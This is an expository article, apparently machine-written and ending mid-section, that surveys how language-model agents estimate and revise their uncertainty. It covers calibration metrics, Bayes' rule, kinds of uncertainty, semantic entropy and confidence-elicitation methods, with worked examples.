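# How Language-Model Agents Handle Uncertainty and Keep Conclusions Open to Revision

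## Agents, probabilities and the measures of good confidence

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening files, running code or querying a database. It chooses each new action based on the results of earlier ones. Typical uses are software repair, travel booking and research. Uncertainty arises throughout this work because the request may be unclear, a supposed fact may be false, or a conclusion may not follow from what the agent has accepted. To handle uncertainty well, an agent needs to estimate its own chance of being right realistically, judge when to look further, weigh sources that disagree, and be ready to give up a conclusion when later evidence counts against it.

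Researchers have studied the first of these abilities most, though usually in a simpler setting than an agent's. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most researchers studying uncertainty in large language models (LLMs) still prompt a model once and score its single answer. Agent researchers have adopted the vocabulary and measures of that work almost unchanged.

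### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent; other agents work in much the same way. The program first builds a prompt, a text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model reads the prompt and generates a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. The message may be a report of a finished job or a question.

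Each tool call is an action, and its result is an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations on one task is a trajectory. The context, which is the text the model reads at each pass, grows with the trajectory. In Codex, for example, every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the context passes a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter version that represents what has happened so far.

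Agents also write notes to themselves. *ReAct* (2022), an early and much-copied method for prompting agents, added free text to the actions a model could take at each step. Such a "thought" has no effect on the outside world, so it brings back no observation, but it stays in the context, where later steps can build on it.

Answering a single question takes only one pass through the same loop, which removes most of what makes an agent's uncertainty hard to handle. Oh and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent. At the start it may lack the dates, the budget or the traveller's view on layovers. It can reduce its uncertainty as it works by asking the traveller or querying the booking database, which it can see only through those queries. A model that answers one question can't gather information this way. The booking agent can also do something costly to undo, such as paying for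 the wrong ticket.

### Confidence and evidence

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1, given as the probability that an answer or action is right. Philosophers have long interpreted probability as a degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the subjectivist view that beliefs vary in strength and that an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

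It matters whether an agent's confidence refers to the chance that the next step works or the chance that the whole task succeeds. The probability also depends on the information available. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given what is known when someone asks, which could be the task description alone, half a trajectory, or a finished piece of code. An agent can therefore report 0.6 before starting and 0.8 near the end without contradicting itself.

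Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move such a number. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a coding agent gives its repair a 60% chance of being right, which makes the odds 1.5, and then runs the project's tests. Correct repairs pass these tests 90% of the time, and faulty ones pass 30% of the time because the tests do not cover everything. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, so it raises the odds to 4.5 and the probability to about 82%.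 A failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and lowers the probability to about 18%. If faulty repairs passed as often as correct ones, a pass would not change the probability.

The agent loop does not perform this multiplication. It appends the test result to the context, and any confidence the model then reports comes from ordinary text generation. Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging that confidence.

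### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be checked over many reports, but a single report of 80% can hardly be right or wrong, since either outcome is compatible with it. The agent's confidence is calibrated if, among all the cases where it reports a probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out right. If *c* is the confidence and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, calibration requires Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the agent uses.

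Calibration alone does not make an agent's confidence informative. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard example of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts carry no information about which cases will succeed. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent can also discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated.

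Three measures recur throughout the research. Each uses *N* cases, where case *i* has a confidence *c*ᵢ and an outcome *y*ᵢ.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *b* by its number of cases *n_b*:

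$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Zero is the best value. A common choice is ten bins of equal width, which *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses for agents. Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins and the way they are divided can change which method scores best. Errors inside a bin can also cancel out. For example, an agent might report 81% confidence on one group of tasks and always succeed, then report 89% on an equally large group and succeed 69% of the time. If both groups fall in the same bin, the average confidence is 85%, the success rate is 84.5%, and the measured error is close to zero.

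**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is again better. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or stating something other than what they believed. The squared distance has this property. If the true chance of success is *q* and the agent reports *c*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*², which simplifies to (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *c* equals *q*, so an agent minimizes the penalty it expects by reporting the probability it believes. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0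 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1.

Because the score rewards calibration and discrimination together, a single figure does not show which of them is lacking. It can still be usefully compared with the score of a forecaster who has no skill. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who stated a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

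**AUROC** measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the quantity has a simpler reading. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

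An AUROC of 1 means that every success was given higher confidence than every failure, and random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, reports 80% confidence on each, and succeeds on five. All ten cases fall in one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.80 − 0.50, so ECE is 0.30. Each success adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.34. Every success has the same confidence as every failure, so AUROC is 0.5. If the agent instead reports 50% each time, ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.25, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the agent's confidence still doesn't separate its successes from its failures. The third row of the table adds an agent that reports higher confidence on the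 tasks it succeeds on.

| Confidence reported on ten tasks, five of them successes | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on each success, 10% on each failure | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second agent has the best ECE, but anyone deciding which results to check by hand would much prefer the third. It is slightly too cautious, but its confidence perfectly separates its correct results from its wrong ones. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% would succeed on exactly eight of ten tasks only about 30% of the time, so in most batches it would show some calibration error by chance.

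Real agents show the same split between the two qualities. Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, attempt 100 software tasks, then had other agents built on the same model review the results. The reviewers estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the actual success rate was 35%. Their ECE was 0.42 and their Brier score was 0.40. A reviewer that always predicted 35% would have had a better Brier score, about 0.23. The reviewers' AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

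The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from reported confidence to actual success, and ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.01. This cannot improve AUROC, because a rising curve keeps the cases in the same order. Like the move from 80% to 50% in the small example, it only corrected the level of confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, report a similar result on a set of hard science questions, using a simpler correction called temperature scaling. With confidence taken from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its last step, ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 while AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610. Uniform overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to remove given past cases with known outcomes, but improving poor discrimination requires better information about each case.

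Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the confidence estimates are used. Discrimination matters more when sending the doubtful half of an agent's work to a human reviewer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* measures this by reporting, alongside ECE and the Brier score, the success rate when an agent attempts only the half of its tasks with the highest early confidence. A forecast that gave every task the same confidence would not raise that rate. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the probability itself, such as whether a 5% risk of deleting the wrong records is tolerable.

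All three measures require each case to be labelled a success or a failure. The right label is usually clear for a quiz answer but often unclear for one step in the middle of a long task, and many evaluations give every step the outcome of the whole trajectory. Steps that share an outcome this way are not independent trials, so statistical intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow.

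### Provisional conclusions

Most actions cannot be scaled to match an agent's confidence. An agent that is 70% sure which file contains a fault must still either edit that file or leave it alone, and once it starts editing, it reasons as if the fault were there. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes accepting a proposition as taking it as a premise in practical reasoning and action, which requires no particular level of confidence that it is true. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial while privately believing the client guilty. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. For example, an agent might accept that a database is a disposable test copy when it only needs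 to read a few rows, but not when its next command would erase everything.

A provisional conclusion is one accepted for use now and open to withdrawal on later evidence. Acceptance alone does not require that openness. A lawyer, for example, can have a professional duty to keep accepting a claim after a damaging witness appears. But an agent that has provisionally concluded that a database is a test copy should drop that conclusion as soon as it finds live customer orders there.

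Agents cannot avoid such conclusions by waiting until they are sure, because they must act to get much of the evidence. For example, an agent cannot test a repair until it has made one, and it cannot make one until it has settled on a likely cause. At some point the agent must also commit, meaning that it stops gathering evidence and gives an answer or takes a final action, usually with some questions still open.

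Early conclusions then become premises for later steps. This happens almost automatically because a guess written down at the third step is still in the model's context at the thirtieth, and nothing marks it as a guess unless the agent labelled it as one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes how a small early error, such as misreading an ambiguous request, can spread through later steps and lead to a confidently wrong outcome. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for cases where an agent settles early and so shuts out a useful revision. The agent doesn't crash in these cases, and its work can look coherent from start to finish.

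Repeating a task is a limited safeguard against error, because an agent can reach the same wrong conclusion many times. Mehta and Datta ran an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching. On 21 of the 94 questions in their main analysis, at least 60% of the runs gave the same answer, but no more than 20% of the runs were correct.

To keep a conclusion open to revision, an agent must therefore track what depends on it, as well as give it a modest probability. Suppose the flight-booking agent reads "Friday" as this coming Friday, searches for fares, rules out two airlines and picks a connection, and the traveller then mentions a conference that starts the week after. Changing the date is easy, but the agent must also notice that the fares, the excluded airlines and the connection all depended on the old date, and check each of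 them again. Logicians and computer scientists have developed formal theories of this kind of revision, which centre on tracking which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

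## Uncertainty about meaning, facts and inference

An agent's conclusion can depend on different kinds of assumptions, which it would have to check in different ways. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent which of a company's four suppliers was "reliable" in March. The agent takes "reliable" to mean "on time", opens the delivery records, finds that Supplier B had the highest share of on-time deliveries, and names Supplier B.

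Semantic uncertainty is doubt about what a request, a term or a source means. The manager may have meant something other than "on time", such as few defective parts. Factual uncertainty is doubt about whether a factual claim is true. The records may be wrong, perhaps because warehouse staff enter arrival dates from memory at the end of the week. Inferential uncertainty is doubt about whether a conclusion follows from what the agent has accepted. Even if the manager did mean "on time" and every date is correct, the conclusion may not follow, because an order that never arrived leaves no delivery record. A supplier that failed to deliver half its orders could still have a perfect score on the rest.

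This division is a convenient way to organize the subject, but no standard taxonomy uses it. A survey of agents, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), comes close, describing uncertainty as an agent's confidence in its interpretation of instructions, its planning or the outcomes of its actions. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) instead distinguishes "epistemological" uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of a system, from "ontological" uncertainty in the system itself. Lin and colleagues list five sources, including unreliable tools and claims passed on by other agents, and accept that these can overlap. Sorting doubts by what they are about is useful because it suggests how to resolve them. The agent can ask the manager what "reliable" means, compare the dates with the carriers' invoices, or look for orders that its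 calculation left out.

### Combining the three doubts

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to its reading of "reliable", 0.9 to the relevant records being right given that reading, and 0.95 to the inference given both. The probability that all three hold is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.684$$

Each assumption looks fairly safe, but there is almost one chance in three that at least one of them fails.

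The multiplication is exact only because each probability is conditional on the ones before it. Lin and colleagues likewise note that multiplying the overall chance of success at each step of a trajectory can give the wrong answer. In the supplier case, the delivery dates might have a 0.9 probability of being right, while the defect log, which the agent would need if the manager meant quality, has a 0.5 probability. The overall chance that the relevant records are right is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. Using 0.82 instead of 0.9 would give a product of 0.623, which is too low.

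Even when calculated correctly, the product is only a lower bound on the probability that Supplier B is the right answer, because a conclusion can be true by luck when the reasoning behind it is faulty. For example, Supplier B might also have the fewest defects, or the errors in the dates might not change the ranking. If the answer were still right in a quarter of the cases where something failed, its probability would be 0.684 + 0.316 × 0.25, or about 0.763.

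The agent can also use the product to see which check would help most. If the manager confirms the agent's reading, the first factor becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.855. If the agent checks the records and finds them right, the product rises only to 0.76, and confirming the inference alone would raise it to 0.72. Asking the manager a short question about one word would therefore help more than auditing every delivery date.

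### Chance and ignorance

Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from the inherent randomness of an event, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge. Whether a supplier's next lorry will break down is largely a matter of chance, but an agent could learn how often the supplier's lorries break down by looking at more records. Researchers therefore often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible.

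A popular formula separates the two using entropy, written H, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. It assumes a range of candidate models, written θ, that could all explain the data. If *y* is the outcome to be predicted,

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid \theta)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid \theta))\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

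The aleatoric term is the average uncertainty within each candidate model. The epistemic term, called mutual information, measures how much the candidates disagree.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not suit language-model agents, partly because researchers define the two parts in contradictory ways. Their main example is a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two. Applied to suppliers, the learner might believe that a supplier is either always on time or never on time, with equal probability. The outcome is certain under either possibility, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is at its maximum, one bit. But other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many candidate models remain, and by that definition the learner has almost none. The two definitions can also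 rank cases in opposite orders. A learner that considers every on-time rate from 0% to 100% equally likely has only about 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty by the formula, but the maximum amount if one counts the remaining models.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data will not remove. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because even the best straight line has it, while others would call it epistemic because a more flexible model could remove it.

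In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often nearly interchangeable. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means they rank every case in the same order. Aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which is supposedly an epistemic task, and epistemic estimates were as good as aleatoric ones at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

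Some researchers still defend the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, describe a continuing debate in which Sale and colleagues (2026) blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) offers some experimental support for the distinction, using a model designed to estimate the two separately. The model's epistemic estimates followed its prediction errors, and its aleatoric estimates followed disagreement among human annotators where the data recorded it. The high correlations can therefore be avoided, at least with a model designed for that purpose.

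The formula is also hard to apply to a deployed language model, because it needs a range of candidate models and the deployed model is only one. Lin and colleagues point out that applying the formula to a single model makes the epistemic term zero, so everything the model doesn't know counts as chance.

Kirchhof and colleagues' most important objection for agents is that the same doubt can change between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible). Even a better model couldn't tell from the conversation so far what the manager meant by "reliable", so the doubt looks irreducible. But the agent can ask, which makes it reducible. They draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who concluded from work on engineering that the two labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. On that view, the doubt becomes aleatoric when the agent stops asking questions and epistemic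 again if the agent thinks of a new one.

Sorting doubts by subject avoids this problem, since a doubt about the word "reliable" concerns meaning whether or not the manager is available. But a doubt can still change from one kind to another once the agent asks about it. The manager might reply, "Whatever the supply contract counts as reliable." The agent would then face a factual question about what the contract says, and perhaps a new question of meaning about how to read it.

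### Input, knowledge and decoding

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two-way division with three sources that match the stages of producing an answer. Input ambiguity comes from the prompt, knowledge gaps from what the model failed to learn in training, and decoding randomness from how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. To measure each source, the researchers varied its stage, held the other two fixed and computed semantic entropy, a measure of how far the resulting answers differ in meaning.

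For input ambiguity, they had another model write five paraphrases of each question and collected one answer to each paraphrase. For knowledge gaps, they made five slightly different versions of the model by training small sets of extra weights from different random starting points. For decoding randomness, they asked the same model each question five times, with its words sampled at random. They then tested how well each uncertainty score picked out wrong answers on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

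| Questions | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 (8B) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score did no better than chance on general-knowledge questions, where missing knowledge should matter most. This is probably because the five versions shared nearly all their weights and so had the same gaps. No score worked well on the mathematics problems, and for Gemma two scores tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models were confidently following wrong lines of reasoning. That would be a failure of inference, which is not one of their categories.

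The input score also measures more than ambiguity. In the researchers' own example, a question asking which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993 has an input uncertainty of 0.72. The question has one clear meaning, so the score mostly reflects how easily rewording it changes the model's answer. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that paraphrasing can also hide real ambiguity, because a generated paraphrase may keep only one interpretation, as it would if it replaced "reliable" with "punctual".

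Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that their sources of uncertainty interact and do not add up to a total. The scores can still serve as warnings. On TriviaQA, the failure rate was 17% when the input and decoding scores were both low and 83% when both were high. But a high score is much better evidence that an answer is wrong than of what caused the error.

### A narrower use of "semantic" and "factual"

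Some researchers already use the words "semantic" and "factual" for kinds of uncertainty, in a narrower sense. For Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, factual uncertainty concerns whether generated content is true, while semantic uncertainty covers the several meanings or continuations that a prompt allows. They compare the first to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatoric. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, adopt the same pair. (The trajectories in their title are paths through a model's internal layers, not sequences of an agent's actions.)

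Both groups use multiple-choice questions to isolate factual uncertainty. A model that must answer with a letter from A to D cannot word the same answer in several ways, so differences in wording do not affect the measurement. The question itself can still be vague. If it asks which supplier was reliable, listing four suppliers as options does not clarify what "reliable" means. The format also counts errors of inference as factual errors. One of Eusebi and colleagues' five datasets tests commonsense inference, where a model can choose the wrong letter without being mistaken about any stated fact. The results on "factual uncertainty" therefore cover wrong answers from any cause.

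### Separating the kinds in practice

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) controls the source of a model's uncertainty through the question, rather than trying to infer it from the model's answers. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several right answers, any of which would do, and one left out details that anyone would need to answer it. They tested 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models and rated each method by how well it would reject wrong answers before right ones, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

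Averaged over the models, all 16 methods scored highest on questions with a single answer. The best method scored 0.644 on those questions and 0.392 on questions with several correct answers. The score for using the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. For methods that use the model's probabilities, much of the drop occurs because the probability is split among the correct answers. If a question has *N* equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each answer has probability 1/*N* and an uncertainty score of log *N*. A model that knows both main factions in the English Civil War can therefore appear uncertain when asked to name one.

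Ambiguous questions, by contrast, produced lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers did, because the models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one interpretation and answered consistently. In a limited test, two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same general decline when the researchers added sources of uncertainty beyond missing knowledge.

Agents have several right actions to choose from at almost every step. The purchasing agent could begin with the delivery records or with the list of orders, and a model that splits its probability evenly between them has one bit of entropy over its next action, even if both routes lead to the right answer. With four equally likely good openings, it would have two bits. High entropy at a step can therefore mean that the agent doesn't know what to do or that it has several good choices. Lin and colleagues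 call the second case "benign diversity among equally valid actions". Low entropy is also ambiguous. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that it can accompany either justified confidence or premature commitment to a wrong path.

Grouping answers by meaning helps when a model has phrased one answer in several ways. It does not help much with actions, because opening a delivery log and opening an order list are different actions, not two phrasings of the same one. Lin and colleagues observe that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task, which the agent may not know until later.

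Clarifying a question gives some information about why a model is uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced uncertainty most when the question was ambiguous and least when the model lacked knowledge. But even when the model lacked knowledge, uncertainty fell by 24% in one test and 52% in another, so a drop does not prove that the question was ambiguous. Separating ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty can still be useful, even if the separation is rough. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a signal for ambiguity and predicted errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of up to 0.904, although the method needed training questions labelled for ambiguity.

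### The case for a single score

If the kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate, an agent might do better to keep one number. Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to explain their doubts in words, but accept that a number is better when the recipient is another program. A program can easily compare 0.684 with a threshold, but it would first have to interpret a paragraph about the possible meanings of "reliable".

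Decision theory offers a stronger argument. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider the aleatoric–epistemic division too coarse for all the quantities that researchers want it to describe. They start instead from the decision to be made, and define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available action:

$$h = \min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a, z)]$$

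Here *a* is an action, *z* is the unknown state of the world, and ℓ(*a*, *z*) is the loss from taking that action in that state. Suppose the loss is 1 for naming the wrong supplier and 0 for naming the right one. If Supplier B is the best choice and is right with probability 0.763, the agent's uncertainty is 0.237. Doubts that do not affect the decision add nothing to this figure. If Supplier B were certain to come first under every plausible meaning of "reliable", doubt about the word would not increase it. Having two equally good places to start looking would not increase it either, but would raise the entropy over actions, so expected loss is the better guide.

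Alamri and colleagues also begin with a single expected loss, but show that it can be split into parts, including several familiar measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One part compares the model's beliefs with reality, and the model generally cannot calculate it from its own predictions. Expected loss is therefore only as trustworthy as the beliefs used to calculate it. For example, an agent that never considered that "reliable" might refer to defects would report a low expected loss but could still be wrong.

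A single score can be enough to decide whether an answer is good enough to give, but improving a doubtful answer requires at least a rough idea of where the doubt comes from. An agent that knows only the figure 0.684 cannot tell that asking the manager could raise it to 0.855, while checking the records could raise it only to 0.76. Bickford Smith and colleagues' approach can compare such options by calculating how much each is expected to reduce the loss. To do this, the agent must estimate how likely each reading is, how far it can trust the records, and how its conclusion depends on both.

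## Estimating confidence in a single answer

The purchasing agent needs probabilities to choose between asking the manager and auditing the records. Researchers have four main ways to get them from a language model. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, compare several of its answers to the same question, ask it how confident it is, or train a predictor on past answers marked right or wrong. Most tests of these methods use single questions, usually short factual ones with an answer key.

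### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can use the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. If the model gives 0.7 to A and divides the other 0.3 among B, C and D, it answers A with a confidence of 0.7. Eusebi and colleagues call this the default method for such questions. It requires no extra computation, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway.

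A longer answer has a probability for each of its *T* tokens. *Semantic Energy* (2025) multiplies them to get the probability of a whole answer *x* to a question *q*:

$$p(x \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, q)$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so a long answer gets a low score even if every token in it was highly probable. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length but not for wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on correct answers but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

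Token probabilities tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The training penalty for a text *x* is −log *p*(*x*). If a model gave too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the average penalty. A model that has settled at a minimum therefore can't have much error of this kind. The argument covers only this overall error, not the gap at each confidence level, which ECE measures.

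In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for answers that score well. This stage no longer trains the model to match the probabilities of text, so nothing keeps the model's own probabilities calibrated. People who use a released model normally get the version trained this way, and some commercial providers withhold its token probabilities.

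### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that picks its tokens at random, according to their probabilities, can answer the same question differently each time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed, measures how far those answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps:

1. The evaluator samples several answers to one question.
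2. A program groups the answers by meaning. It uses another model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "a city in France" do not, because a city in France need not be Paris. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
3. The program computes the entropy over the groups.

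In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a group is simply its share of the samples. If *K* samples fall into *M* groups and group *k* has *n_k* members, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{K}$$

If six of ten samples mean A, three mean B and one means C, the groups contribute −0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.31, −0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.36 and −0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.23, for a total entropy of about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Without the grouping, if all ten answers differed in wording, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. The version in *Semantic Energy* adds up the answers' probabilities within each group instead of counting answers.

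| Ten samples grouped by meaning | Share of the commonest answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 A, 5 B | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6 A, 3 B, 1 C | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Ten different meanings | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not the probability that any one of them is right. An even split between A and B has lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split, even though A's share is smaller (0.5 rather than 0.6). Someone who wants a confidence estimate for A in the 6–3–1 split could use its share, 0.6, but would still have to check how often answers with a 60% share are right.

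The method is expensive because ten samples cost ten times as much as one answer, and grouping them can take 45 comparisons in each direction if no two answers match. Fewer samples cost less but are more likely to miss rare answers. Even ten samples have a 35% chance of missing a meaning that the model would give one time in ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore estimates semantic entropy from a limited number of calls to the model, and adds calls until the estimate is good enough.

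Long texts need a further step, because two biographies of the same person rarely imply each other in full. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 new answers by whether they support it, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over those three groups. It would be zero whether all 25 answers supported the claim or all 25 contradicted it, so an evaluator also needs to check which group is largest.

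Consistent errors are a more serious problem, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just as ten identical right ones do. Sampling would have helped when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. But when they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so more samples like these would only have made a wrong answer look better supported.

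*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often further samples from a model unanimously support its wrong answers. It compared each answer to 100 general-knowledge questions with three further samples from the same model. One model made nine errors, four of them with unanimous support, and another made eight, two of them with unanimous support. A unanimous error gets the highest possible agreement score, so a right answer can at best tie with it. Four such errors out of nine therefore limit the first model's AUROC for agreement to 0.78. The measured AUROCs were 0.765 for the first model and 0.790 for the second.

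### Verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, either as a percentage added to its answer or in reply to a later question about that answer. This method takes only a few extra tokens and works with services that don't provide token probabilities. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probability it assigns to the token "True" is used as the confidence.

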